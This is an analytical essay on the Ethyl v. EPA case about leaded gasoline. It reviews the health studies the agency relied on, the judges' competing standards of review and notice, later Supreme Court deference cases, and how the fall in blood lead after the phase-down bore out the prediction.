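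Wright answered that nothing in the record supported this objection, and that because lead gets into food mainly from soil, where food is grown may matter more than what it costs. This is possible, but it was also a guess, and city and suburb differed in more than diet, since cities had older housing. Wilkey also cited an estimate by Carl Shy, an EPA scientist, that the difference in air lead explained only three percent of the difference in blood lead between city and suburb. The EPA's reanalysis found that air lead was a significant influence on blood lead, though not the largest one. These findings can both be true, because a statistically significant effect may still be small.

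DuPont sponsored a study by Azar and colleagues, who tested five groups of 30 people: taxi drivers in Los Angeles and Philadelphia, and DuPont employees in Los Angeles and two small towns. They monitored the air each person breathed for two to four weeks. Across all 150 people, they found no significant correlation between lead in the air and lead in the body. But in Los Angeles, the only city with two groups, the taxi drivers had about 25 percent more lead in their blood than the DuPont office workers. The drivers' air contained about 6 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, and the office workers' about 3. The researchers listed the study's faults, including the mixture of occupations and seasons and the lack of data on diet.

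The Los Angeles drivers also provide a check on the EPA's calculation. They breathed air with 6.1 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, so a "standard" man in their place would absorb about 37 micrograms a day from the air and 57 to 67 in all. His blood lead should have been close to 40 or higher, but the drivers averaged 24.6. The lowest values the EPA tried, 15 cubic metres and 17 percent, give a total of 36 to 46 micrograms a day, which fits the drivers better. The drivers may have eaten unusually little lead, but the calculation probably overestimated how far city air would raise an ordinary adult's blood lead.

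Two foreign studies added little. A team in Japan, where the air averaged only 0.65 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, copied the Seven Cities design. They could not establish a direct relationship between lead in the air and lead in the blood either, but again found slightly more lead in the blood of city people. They cautioned that without monitoring individuals nobody could be sure the air was responsible. In London, Jones and colleagues compared taxi drivers on day and night shifts and found no significant difference in blood lead. They assumed that the day drivers breathed more lead because their blood showed more exposure to exhaust fumes, but they did not measure lead in the air.

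The EPA discounted the London result partly because the researchers had not measured lead in the air. It was less strict with two studies of towns with lead smelters, which also lacked air measurements but found more lead in the blood of people living nearby. Wright accepted the smelter studies as rough, qualitative support for the EPA's position. The London study deserved the same limited weight as evidence against it.

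Wright thought the study by Daines and colleagues was perhaps the most important of the surveys because each of its two parts covered a single neighbourhood. In the first part, over two years, the researchers tested black women living at three distances from a major highway. In the second, over three months, they tested white women living at two distances from another highway.

| Distance from highway | Lead in air (micrograms per m³) | Average blood lead (micrograms) |
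|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood: 3.7 m | 4.60 | 23.1 |
| First neighbourhood: 38.1 m | 2.41 | 17.4 |
| First neighbourhood: 121.9 m | 2.24 | 17.6 |
| Second neighbourhood: 33.5 m | 1.95 | 15.7 |
| Second neighbourhood: 457 m | 1.73 | 16.1 |

The women beside the first highway had about a third more lead in their blood than their neighbours. The companies argued that the second neighbourhood contradicted this, since blood lead there was slightly higher farther from the road. Daines had tested that difference and found it insignificant, and Wright pointed out that nobody in the second group lived close enough to the highway for the air to differ much. This answer is convincing, but it means the positive result comes entirely from one group of women beside one road. Wilkey also noted that Daines had not controlled for other sources of lead, the same fault for which the EPA rejected studies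 it disliked.

### The chamber and isotope experiments

In two experiments, researchers controlled or traced what people ate. In Albany, New York, volunteer prisoners lived for weeks in a sealed chamber and breathed air with added lead for 23 hours a day. A control group ate the same food but breathed almost clean air, with 0.2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, and their blood lead hardly changed. Among prisoners exposed to 3.2 micrograms per cubic metre, blood lead rose from 19 to 25 in 11 weeks. Among those exposed to 10.9 micrograms, it rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks.

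The companies objected that the second group breathed air with twice as much lead as the worst city air, yet their blood lead still did not reach 40. Wright replied that the companies were in effect complaining that the researchers had not continued until the men were poisoned. The prisoners' food contained only about 100 micrograms of lead a day, so men on an ordinary diet would probably have reached higher levels. Still, the experiment could not show where blood lead would have levelled off.

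The companies also objected that the lead particles in the chamber differed from those in exhaust. The researchers admitted this, but more than 80 percent of their particles were small enough to breathe in, about the same proportion as Azar had found in city air.

In the other experiment, Rabinowitz, Wetherill and Kopple kept a man in a hospital-style metabolic unit for 160 days and gave him low-lead food containing a tracer, an unusual isotope of lead. The tracer let them distinguish the lead he ate from the lead he breathed. The air contained 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, a common level in large cities. They concluded that he absorbed about 15 micrograms of lead a day from the air and that this supplied 28 percent of the lead in his blood. Preliminary results from a second man were similar.

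Wright was impressed that the EPA's calculation had predicted 29 percent. The amounts agree less closely than the percentages, since the calculation gives 12 micrograms a day from the air (20 × 2 × 30%), not 15. The study had two subjects, so nobody could tell how typical either figure was. The companies raised this objection, and the researchers freely admitted it.

The most persuasive thing about the air studies is that they roughly agree on the size of the effect. Dividing the difference in blood lead by the difference in air lead shows how much each extra microgram per cubic metre added to the blood:

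| Comparison | Extra lead in air | Extra lead in blood | Blood increase per unit of air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, drivers and office workers in Los Angeles | about 3 | about 5 | about 1.6 |
| Daines, women beside the first highway and farther away | about 2.3 | about 5.6 | about 2.5 |
| Chamber, lower dose | 3.0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Chamber, higher dose | 10.7 | 17 | 1.6 |

At this rate, the difference of 0.22 micrograms in air lead in the second Daines neighbourhood should have produced a difference in blood lead of about half a microgram, which is too small to detect. Air at 2 micrograms per cubic metre would add roughly 3 to 5 micrograms to a person's blood lead, and air at 5 would add 8 to 13. That is a substantial share for someone whose level is about 20. It would not by itself raise that person's level to 40, but it could raise the level of someone already at 30 because of food or paint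 to 40. These figures therefore give stronger support to the EPA's claim that exhaust contributed significantly to total exposure than to its claim about how many adults were over the limit.

### Children and dust

The EPA was most worried about city children and made a separate argument about them. It argued that city dust and dirt contain a lot of lead, that most of this lead comes from exhaust, and that many small children eat dirt, a habit called pica. It concluded that these children must swallow lead from exhaust and absorb some of it.

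The first and third steps were well supported. The National Academy panel reported average lead concentrations in city dust of 1,636 parts per million at residential sites and 2,413 at commercial ones, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200. A gram of the residential dust would contain 1,636 micrograms of lead, several times what an adult swallowed in a day's food. The panel also found that at least half of small children had pica, in middle-class as well as poor families. Children may absorb up to half of the lead in their food, far more than adults do. Animal experiments suggested that the body takes up lead from dust too.

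The second step was more doubtful because paint also ends up in dust. The companies conceded that lead from exhaust settles on the ground, but argued that it settles in the road and that the lead where children play came from paint or factories. Wright answered that city children play in the streets. Wilkey objected that children young enough to eat dirt are not the ones playing in heavy traffic. He concluded that the chance that they swallowed lead from exhaust was no better than even.

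This objection to Wright's answer is sensible, but the EPA had better evidence than children playing in the street. Researchers had found dust inside homes that was 0.05 to 0.2 percent lead, so children could come into contact with lead indoors. A study in Vermont found more lead in house dust beside busy roads than on side streets.

Researchers in Rochester, New York, found lead dust on the hands of inner-city children with high blood lead, which suggested that the children were getting lead into their mouths from their hands. In Charleston, South Carolina, children who lived near soil high in lead had higher blood lead than children in randomly chosen homes. In El Paso, Texas, children who lived farther from a smelter had lower blood lead. These studies made it likely that children swallow lead from dust, but the source of the lead in Charleston was unclear, and the lead in El Paso came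 from the smelter rather than from cars.

The study that tied children's blood lead most directly to traffic came from Newark, New Jersey. In May 1973 the investigators reported no significant relationship between blood lead and living near traffic, and added, "We only wish our results were more positive." By November they had added a group of children with blood lead below 40 and found a significant relationship. Children within 100 feet of busy roads had higher levels, and among these children the levels rose with traffic.

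The EPA said that the companies had given no reason why the investigators should not add data. Adding data can be reasonable when a sample is made up mostly of children with high lead levels, because there is little variation to explain. But investigators who get a negative result, wish for a positive one and then try again are more likely to find a relationship by chance. The second Newark result needed to be replicated independently before it could count as strong evidence.

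Ethyl had its own evidence from one of its scientists, Gary Ter Haar, who looked for lead-210, a radioactive isotope more common in settled dust than in paint. He and his co-author tested the stools of eight children whom doctors suspected of absorbing too much lead. Six were passing unusually large amounts of ordinary lead, but none had more lead-210 than a group of normal children. The two concluded that the children had not been eating dust.

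The EPA objected that the researchers had not measured how much lead-210 the children got from food and air. Wright added that six children might not be typical, which is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of the tracer experiment on two men. One or two subjects can show that something happens, though it takes many more to show that it rarely does. But the EPA also used the two men to estimate how much lead people absorb, and two subjects are no better than six for that purpose.

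The companies mainly replied that lead paint poisons children, which the EPA had never denied. The agency answered that up to 60 percent of overexposed children in some studies lived in homes without peeling paint. Wilkey pointed out that nobody had shown exhaust to be the cause in those homes, and that the EPA's paper also listed food, water, pottery, toys, pencils and solder as possible sources. He quoted two of the agency's planning staff, who had no objection to the dust chapter as a scientific report but found that none of its studies "directly implicated" car exhaust in harming anyone.

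Wright did not think this mattered. He held that a reasonable hypothesis could support a rule under a precautionary statute, and that the EPA had more evidence for the dust hypothesis than the plaintiffs in *Reserve Mining* had for theirs. Tests in that case had not found asbestos fibres in long-time residents who drank the water, whereas lead was plainly present in the children. He also used the dust hypothesis only as additional support for the rule and did not decide whether it would have been enough alone.

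### The criticism from other agencies

Wilkey gave great weight to criticism of the EPA by scientists elsewhere in the government. Edward David, who directed the White House science office, wrote in 1972 that the EPA's position was "unsupported by the evidence". The Commerce Department called it "largely conjectural". William Pecora, Under Secretary of the Interior, thought the EPA had read the National Academy report one-sidedly and that the Academy's panel had found no health reason to restrict lead in gasoline. Merlin DuVal, the senior health official at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), wrote that no firm evidence traced lead poisoning in humans to gasoline.

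These letters concerned the first paper, whose approach the EPA then abandoned. The criticism of the second paper matters more. Charles Powell of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health wrote that he and his colleagues were not persuaded that reducing lead in gasoline would significantly improve public health. He found the paper often speculative and complained that it relied on unpublished work he could not check.

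Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of HEW, also saw "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public, but he said it might add to the total lead in the body and so reduce people's reserve against poisoning from other sources. This is nearly the same as the EPA's revised argument. HEW and the EPA seem to have disagreed less about the science than about whether such a contribution justified a rule.

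Wilkey described the government's experts as unanimous. Wright showed that this was no longer true by August 1973, when Richardson's successor, Caspar Weinberger, endorsed removing lead from gasoline as long as nothing more harmful replaced it. Wright also thought Interior and Commerce represented interests other than health. He cited the EPA's count of independent scientists, who favoured the rule by about two to one.

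That count is weak evidence, because the EPA made it itself and acknowledged that most of the favourable comments offered support without new data. One also cannot dismiss Powell or the White House science office as speaking for industry. Wilkey also noted that none of these critics commented on the third paper. The letters show that competent people outside the companies doubted the prediction, but a court asking only whether the EPA's judgment was rational did not have to find that everyone agreed with it.

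### Whether weak studies add up

Wilkey compared the EPA's reasoning to a chain from the gasoline tank to the bloodstream, which fails if any link is missing. Wright treated the evidence as cumulative. The D.C. Circuit said in its syllabus that the EPA could rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", and that a conclusion is more likely to be accurate when more such results support it.

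Each description is right about a different part of the case. The dust argument was a chain of steps that all had to be true. If each of four independent steps is 80 percent likely, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent. Several studies can together strengthen the evidence for a single step, such as absorption from the air, as long as they are not all wrong for the same reason.

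Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that exhaust raises blood lead. Five weak studies then come out positive, and a positive result is twice as likely if exhaust does raise blood lead as if it does not. If the studies' errors are independent, each study doubles the odds, so five raise them to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. If one flaw would mislead all five in the same way, the other four add nothing to the first, and the odds stay at 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

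The surveys on which the EPA relied shared a flaw. The city and suburban comparisons, the Los Angeles survey, the Daines study and the Newark study all compared people closer to traffic with people farther from it, and none of the researchers controlled for diet. If people near traffic also got more lead from food or old buildings, anyone relying on these surveys would wrongly attribute that extra lead to the air. Another survey of the same kind would do little to rule this out.

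The chamber and tracer experiments did not have this problem, since the researchers knew what their subjects ate or could trace it. They had few subjects, short periods and artificial particles, but these weaknesses were unrelated to who lives beside a highway. So the EPA had something closer to two independent kinds of evidence than to a dozen independent studies. Because the two kinds also gave similar estimates of the effect, the agency's case on absorption was respectable.

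In a footnote, Wright cited a Massachusetts judge who had written in 1850 that inferences strengthen one another when they come from "independent sources, different from each other". But he did not ask which of the EPA's sources were independent. A fair tally also has to include negative results. If the Seven Cities Study's comparison of city and suburb counts for the EPA, its failure to find any relationship between cities should count at least a little against the agency.

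### False positives and false negatives

Wright also explained why the EPA could discount the surveys that found few adults with blood lead levels above 40 micrograms per 100 grams. Citing a 1967 textbook on preventive medicine, he wrote that uncontrolled variables may hide a real effect, and that a false positive is "considerably less likely" than a false negative.

If people's diets vary widely for reasons unrelated to the air they breathe, the variation obscures any relationship between lead in air and lead in blood, and a small study will probably miss it. The usual 5 percent significance threshold limits false positives due to chance, but many small studies have a much greater risk of missing a real effect.

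Wright's general claim is not true of factors that are correlated with exposure. If poorer families live beside highways and also have more peeling paint, a researcher can find a strong relationship between traffic and blood lead even if exhaust contributes nothing. Larger samples do not remove this error and may make the wrong answer look more certain. Repeated analysis, as in Newark, also raises the chance of a false positive. So Wright could not use his claim to decide which of the studies before him to believe.

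The claim was least helpful on the point for which he used it. Once a person's blood lead level has been measured, differences in diet can obscure its cause but not the level itself, as Wilkey recognized. The EPA complained that the Seven Cities Study had not accounted for other sources of lead. That omission mattered to whether lead in the air affected blood lead, but not to how many people had levels above 40.

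Other reasons for caution about the count were stronger. The EPA admitted that a laboratory could not always reproduce its own blood lead results, and a survey of residents could miss the people most exposed. The agency could also have argued that 0.15 percent of 100 million adults is still 150,000 people. Instead, according to Wilkey, it left the survey out of its table and gave no reason.

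## How closely judges examine an agency's prediction

Wilkey and Wright disagreed about whether the EPA could legally leave the largest survey out of its table without explanation. Wilkey thought an agency had to say why it believed some studies and not others, while Wright thought the judges only had to satisfy themselves that the choice was rational. Neither man was a scientist, so each needed a view of what judges can usefully do with scientific evidence.

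### Findings for facts, reasons for risks

The EPA also had to justify its factual claims more fully than its judgments about risk. The D.C. Circuit required findings on questions of fact, meaning definite conclusions that a court can compare with the evidence. It required only "adequate reasons and explanations" for policy choices, risk assessments and predictions at the frontiers of science.

That phrase comes from *Amoco*, the 1974 case about unleaded gasoline. The oil companies wanted the EPA to publish a finding for every significant choice in the rule. Wright required findings mainly on whether the EPA needed to regulate at all, such as findings that lead ruins catalytic converters and that converters would be in general use on 1975 cars. For most of the detailed choices, he let the EPA give reasons instead of findings.

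One of those choices was how much lead could remain in gasoline sold as unleaded. Witnesses had told the EPA, without contradiction, that converters fail if the gasoline averages more than 0.03 grams of lead per gallon. The EPA set a ceiling of 0.05 grams, expecting the average to stay at or below 0.03. The companies wanted 0.07. Nobody could know in advance what average either ceiling would produce, because refiners would choose how far below it to stay. But Amoco, the only company then delivering unleaded gasoline on a large scale, already averaged 0.03 or less, and 92 percent of its product was at or below 0.05.

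Wright upheld the EPA's figure partly because the agency had to choose between two possible mistakes. Too high a ceiling would ruin converters, and too low a ceiling would make the oil industry clean its pipes and tanks more thoroughly than necessary.

Wright took this reasoning from Judge Carl McGowan's opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. Hodgson* (1974), which concerned a Labor Department limit on asbestos dust in workplaces. McGowan compared some of the department's decisions to a legislator's vote on a bill. Where the science was too new to settle the facts, the department had to weigh "the relative risks of underprotection as compared to overprotection", and judges could not check that judgment against the record as they could a factual finding. Congress had required substantial-evidence review for these workplace rules, but McGowan thought judges had to treat policy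 choices differently whatever the test was called. Later courts applying substantial-evidence review often deferred less to agencies. Two years after *Hodgson*, McGowan voted with Wright in *Ethyl*.

Wilkey rejected the distinction, writing that "all true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else". He was partly right. The fraction of inhaled lead that reaches the blood is a question of fact, even when the answer is uncertain, and so is the number of city adults with more than 40 micrograms in their blood. Calling such an estimate a risk assessment does not make it a matter of policy. The policy questions are how much uncertainty to tolerate and which mistake would be worse. McGowan's argument for deference is strongest on those questions, but the D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA on questions of fact too.

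### When the court does not ask for proof of each step

The D.C. Circuit said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" under these conditions:

- the statute is precautionary;
- the evidence is hard to obtain, uncertain or conflicting;
- the evidence is like that because the question lies at the frontiers of scientific knowledge;
- the purpose of the rule is to protect public health;
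- the decision is that of an expert administrator.

Wright joined the conditions with "and", so an agency presumably has to meet all of them. He put the second and third in one clause, but it helps to separate them because evidence can also be poor when nobody has tried to collect it. An agency that skipped an easy test that could have settled the question would have a weaker claim to this leniency. The court did not have to address this in 1976, since Wright thought there were good reasons why nobody could quickly get better evidence on lead.

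An agency that meets every condition still may not rely on "hunches or wild guesses." This ban is less strict than it sounds, because in *Amoco* Wright had described the EPA's prediction about refiners as largely "an informed hunch or guess" and upheld it anyway. The information behind a guess must be what makes it acceptable. In *Amoco* the EPA had evidence of what one refiner was already achieving and samples from 55 filling stations around New York, 54 of which were under the ceiling.

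### Four views of the judge's task

Wright and Wilkey both started from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), in which the Supreme Court explained arbitrary-and-capricious review. Judges must make a "searching and careful" inquiry into the facts, but the final test is narrow, and they may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

Wright saw no conflict between these instructions. In his view, the more technical the case, the harder judges must work to understand it, because otherwise they cannot tell which questions the agency addressed and which it avoided. Having educated themselves, they must "take a step back" and apply the narrow test, without acting as chemists or statisticians, or as a "superagency". He did not ask whether most of the evidence favoured the EPA, or even whether there was substantial evidence for the rule. (He also deferred to the EPA on what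 "endanger" means, a separate kind of deference that the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright* in 2024.)

Bazelon joined Wright's opinion but thought judges should stay out of the science as far as possible. He called review of mathematical and scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. Such review, he wrote, invites judges with opposing views to make plausible but simplistic judgments about data. He warned the full court against answering the panel in the same way. He wanted courts to insist on good procedure instead, so that other scientists and the public could examine an agency's reasoning. He accepted that a court might still find a scientific decision irrational, but wanted judges to be more reluctant to do so the less they understood the science. McGowan joined Bazelon's opinion.

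Leventhal agreed with Wright "without reservation" and wrote separately only to answer Bazelon, whom he read as proposing no review of substance at all. Leventhal summed up his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." His main argument was constitutional. Courts allow Congress to give agencies broad lawmaking power partly because judges can check that the agencies stay within the statute and act rationally, and that justification fails if judges don't review the substance of agency decisions. He thought judges needed to learn only enough to follow the dispute, not to become experts. He pointed out that they already learn the technology they need for patent cases, and that Congress could create specialized courts if it thought generalists could not do the work.

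Wilkey also claimed to be exercising restraint. He said he was reviewing the EPA's treatment of the evidence, not the evidence itself, and that an agency acts arbitrarily when its argument is missing a step. He relied on *South Terminal Corporation v. EPA* (1974), in which the federal appeals court in Boston said that technical conclusions must rest on "supportable data and methodology". His most specific complaint was that the majority had supplied reasons the EPA never gave, such as the early-warning argument about people who work in traffic. He wrote that judges, like lawyers, may not invent reasons for an agency after the fact.

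### Were the newer studies open to comment?

Bazelon preferred to focus on procedure, but the judges also disagreed about whether the EPA's procedure had been lawful. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, requires agencies to publish a proposal and take comments. Formal comments on the Second Health Document closed on 11 March 1973, and the EPA did not open another comment period for the newer studies in the third document.

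Wright and Wilkey went through the disputed studies one at a time. On many of the dates they agreed.

| Study | Wright's account | Wilkey's account |
|---|---|---|
| Isotope experiments on two men | Early results of one reached the public file in August 1972. A draft on the other followed in May 1973 and the final text in August. | The 1972 letter was only preliminary. The fuller report of that experiment appeared at a conference in October 1973. |
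| Japanese survey | A lead industry group had sent it to the EPA, and Ethyl had it four months before the rule. | The cover said not to cite or quote it, and the Third Health Document never mentioned it. |
| Prison chamber experiment | The early copy cited in the Second Health Document was identical to the printed version. | The public could probably not get the paper until May 1973. |
| Reanalysis of the Seven Cities Study | It only confirmed a finding in the original. The EPA presented it in February 1973 at a meeting Ethyl attended. | It changed the EPA's view of the study, and its date was four days after comments closed. |
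| Newark, Chicago, Philadelphia and Rochester studies of children | They supported a dust hypothesis that was already reasonable and played no part in the decision. | They were crucial to the case about children and arrived in October and November 1973. |

Neither judge objected to the use of the Daines study of women living near highways, which had appeared in the same form in both papers.

The larger disagreement was about what counts as notice. Wright thought the EPA had done more than the law required. It had put even internal memoranda in its public file, sent Ethyl the health documents under a settlement of a freedom-of-information suit, and accepted comments until the last day. He argued that if an agency had to announce which new studies it meant to rely on and invite comments on them, the comments would bring more new information and the process might never end.

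Wilkey answered that the file of everything the EPA received was a "poorly indexed dust bin" from which nobody could tell which items mattered. He counted 24 submissions from 20 people and organizations in the last sixty days, compared with at least 218 commenters earlier. By his count, only one of the 24, from Nalco, criticized the substance of the draft health paper. Wilkey also quoted a 1974 law review article in which Wright himself had said agencies should not rely on data they had not presented for comment.

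The judges also disagreed about how their own court's order to decide within 30 days had affected the EPA's work. MacKinnon, who joined Wilkey on procedure, thought the order had made proper notice impossible. He would have sent the rule back for a new comment period with no fixed deadline. Wright replied that the order had not rushed the EPA, because the agency had already drafted its decision and the health paper. Bazelon complained that the EPA had recorded its steps so poorly that the judges had to reconstruct them. He would ordinarily have sent the rule back for clarification, but he thought the court's order might be to blame and was satisfied that the companies had not suffered.

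Wilkey has the stronger general argument about notice, because people cannot comment effectively on an agency's documents if they have to guess which ones it will use. But his argument is weak for the chamber experiment, whose text never changed, and for the Japanese survey, which had come from the companies' side. It is strongest for the Newark study, where the investigators had reversed their result and the second paper was still unpublished when the rule came out.

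The D.C. Circuit was not fully consistent about the Newark study either. In the section on procedure, Wright wrote that the study played no role in the decision. In his appendix on children and dust, he called it a "major epidemiological study" and used it as evidence linking children's blood lead directly to cars. If the study mattered enough to cite as evidence, the companies had some reason to want a chance to answer it.

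### One record and two conclusions

The judges read the same record and said they were applying nearly the same test. Wright and Wilkey both quoted *Overton Park* and promised not to substitute their judgment for the EPA's, although the Environmental Law Reporter comment described the two sides as totally at odds over the scope of review, among other things. The two judges still disagreed about most of the important studies, which is a problem for all four views.

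Wright could reply that disagreement about the evidence does not matter, because judges under his approach ask whether a reasonable official could have reached the EPA's conclusion, and reasonable officials can differ. But four of the nine judges thought the EPA had not met even this standard, so studying the evidence closely and then deferring to the agency did not produce a predictable answer. This approach also created the temptation Wilkey described, since a judge who has mastered the evidence can often think of better reasons than the agency gave and may find it hard to leave them out of the opinion.

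The split fits Bazelon's diagnosis, since Wright and Wilkey both made the kind of plausible but simplistic judgment he feared. Wright applied a textbook remark about false positives where it did not belong. Wilkey relied on what he called "common-sensical assumptions" about where small children play, although the record contained measurements of lead dust inside homes.

Bazelon's remedy of concentrating on procedure would not have made this case less contentious. Judges don't need to understand chemistry to decide whether companies had fair notice, but they also split five to four on that question. The five judges who upheld the EPA on the evidence also found its procedure lawful, and the four who doubted the evidence found the procedure unlawful. Concentrating on procedure might still improve an agency's work before anyone sues, which was Bazelon's larger hope.

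Leventhal thought the panel had gone wrong because it was confused about how much certainty to expect in a new field, not because judges cannot understand science. Wilkey's demand for a "scientifically demonstrated chain" from gasoline tank to bloodstream supports this explanation. It is close to asking for the proof that a precautionary statute makes unnecessary. But Leventhal did not discuss any studies, so his statement gives little help in deciding how much a judge has to learn, or when a gap in the evidence is serious enough to invalidate a rule.

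Wilkey's test has the same problem, since five colleagues looked at the argument and did not see a fatal gap. Whether a step is missing or merely uncertain depends on how much proof a judge requires for it. His narrower demand, that the EPA explain why it left out the Seven Cities count of adults, holds up better because anyone can check whether the agency gave an explanation without knowing whether the count was right. It seems best to combine this demand with Leventhal's view, so that judges learn enough to follow the argument and then hold the agency to the reasons it gave.

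### The opposite decision

Wright remarked that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, so the ruling settled little about the science. If Train had announced on 28 November that the evidence was too weak, he could have cited the comparison between cities in the Seven Cities Study, the evidence from London taxi drivers and the letters from other departments. The Natural Resources Defense Council would probably have sued, but the same deference would have protected him as long as he gave rational grounds.

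This kind of review protects an agency's judgment whether or not that judgment is cautious. Section 211 allowed the EPA to act early, but in Wright's view the evidence did not require it to. Under the same approach, a regulator that found too little evidence of danger from frontier AI to justify a rule could expect much the same deference as one that decided to restrict the technology.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning does not apply quite equally to decisions to regulate and decisions not to regulate. The court spoke of a "special judicial interest in favor of protection of the health and welfare of people" and excused agencies from step-by-step proof only for rules that protect public health. A decision not to regulate would not qualify on those terms, but this may make little practical difference, because an agency that declines to act does not have to prove that anything causes harm.

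### What the Supreme Court did with these ideas

The Supreme Court reviewed Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule estimating the environmental effects of producing and disposing of reactor fuel, so that parties would not have to argue about them each time a reactor was licensed. It held a hearing but did not allow cross-examination. Four months after *Ethyl*, Bazelon wrote an opinion setting aside the parts of the rule on nuclear waste because the commission's procedures were inadequate for exploring the issues.

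The Supreme Court reversed Bazelon without dissent. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress had set the procedures for informal rulemaking in the Administrative Procedure Act, and that agencies could add to them but courts generally could not make them do so. This ended Bazelon's hope that judges might improve scientific decisions by ordering extra procedure. It did not resolve Wilkey's complaint in *Ethyl*, because he was relying on the notice and comment that the Act itself requires.

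The nuclear rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment. The D.C. Circuit had rejected this assumption because it left out the uncertainty about long-term storage. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. In the Court's opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty and had deliberately used high estimates for other releases in the same table. She added that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

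O'Connor contrasted such predictions with simple findings of fact, much as McGowan and Wright had done. But the judges in *Ethyl* deferred to a prediction of harm, while the justices in *Baltimore Gas* deferred to an assumption that there would be none, so together the cases illustrate the symmetry in Wright's remark fairly well.

Eighteen days later, the Supreme Court limited this deference in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically before it took effect. Car makers planned to install mostly automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure that the rule would lead many more people to wear seat belts.

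All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice Byron White accepted that agencies must often decide before the data settle a question. But an agency cannot justify its choice merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its decision. White also held that judges must review a decision to cancel a rule in the same way as a decision to make one, and may not supply reasons the agency did not give.

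Wilkey made the last of these points in 1976, although he was not the first to do so. Under the *State Farm* test, the EPA's claim about the number of overexposed adults looks vulnerable because the agency didn't mention the largest survey. Its arguments about absorption and about children would probably have held up better. In the document accompanying the rule, the EPA had stated the main objections to those arguments and answered each one, although Wilkey found the answers unconvincing.

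## Whether the prediction about lead proved right

The judges in *Ethyl* could only ask whether the EPA's prediction was reasonable on the evidence available in 1973. Within a decade, researchers could compare the prediction with changes in people's blood lead levels as refiners used less lead.

### The national survey of 1976 to 1980

The best evidence came from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Federal statisticians chose 27,801 people aged 6 months to 74 years to represent the civilian population. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tested blood from 9,933 of them for lead, according to LEAD Action News, an advocacy newsletter. CDC's *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population* reported that average blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre in four years. Over the same period, refiners cut their use of lead from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000,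 according to the D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), a later case about the lead rules.

In 1983, Joseph Annest of the National Center for Health Statistics and his colleagues looked for other explanations for the fall in blood lead, which they put at 5.4 micrograms, or about 37 percent. They found no sign that laboratory errors or the survey's design had produced it. It remained after they allowed for race, sex, age, region, season, income and how urban an area was. They thought changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. Blood lead followed gasoline lead closely in the whole sample and in each group they examined. They acknowledged that a strong correlation does not prove causation, but considered gasoline the most likely explanation.

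This evidence avoids the main flaw of the 1973 surveys, because differences between neighbourhoods cannot by themselves make the whole country's blood lead fall. But anything else that declined in the same years could also explain the fall. The D.C. Circuit pointed to two patterns that help rule out other causes. Blood lead peaked each summer, when people burned the most leaded gasoline, whereas exposure to paint and food was roughly constant all year. Soil in the front yards of city homes also held two to three times as much lead as soil in the back yards.

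Blood lead also fell more than the EPA's 1973 evidence suggested it would. If gasoline caused the whole fall, and blood lead falls in proportion to gasoline lead, then gasoline accounted for 10 or 11 of the original 16 micrograms, or about two thirds. In the tracer experiment the EPA relied on, researchers had attributed 28 percent of one man's blood lead to the air. In Turin, researchers tracked gasoline lead by its isotopes and estimated its share at about 30 percent, according to LEAD Action News.

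These estimates need not conflict. The tracer experiment counted only lead the man breathed in, and changing the isotopes in petrol would not reveal lead from older exhaust already in soil or bone. But other sources of lead may also have declined in the United States, in which case two thirds is too high. The share is still uncertain, but even the lower estimates support the EPA's claim that exhaust contributed significantly to people's total exposure.

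Evidence from other countries mostly agrees. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) added 38 reports to an earlier review of 17 studies and found that blood lead declined as countries removed lead from gasoline. It did not grade the studies for quality. Blood lead also fell in Christchurch, New Zealand, between 1978 and 1984, although the lead content of gasoline did not change, and in several Chinese studies where gasoline already contained little lead. Removing other sources of lead must have helped too. In the United States, restrictions on lead in household paint and plumbing make it hard to say how much of the later decline is due to gasoline.

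### Harm below 40 micrograms

The EPA's warning level of 40 micrograms was much too high. By 1983 the D.C. Circuit could cite studies linking lead to lower intelligence in children at 10 to 15 micrograms. In one, children with 13 micrograms or more averaged seven IQ points lower than children with 12 or less. Differences between the children's families may explain part of that gap. But another study found that children's brain waves changed steadily as lead rose from 6 micrograms to 59, with no safe range at the low end. The EPA called this research suggestive but not fully conclusive, and kept 30 micrograms as its danger point for the time being.

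Later research supported the concern. Oren notes that scientists have since concluded that even very low levels of lead cause neurological deficits such as lost IQ. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025) puts the current American threshold for intervening in a child's case at 3.5 micrograms, less than a tenth of the EPA's old figure. The threshold is a practical one, and doctors know of no safe level. Between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80 percent of children under six had more than 10 micrograms. The average for the whole population is now below 1.

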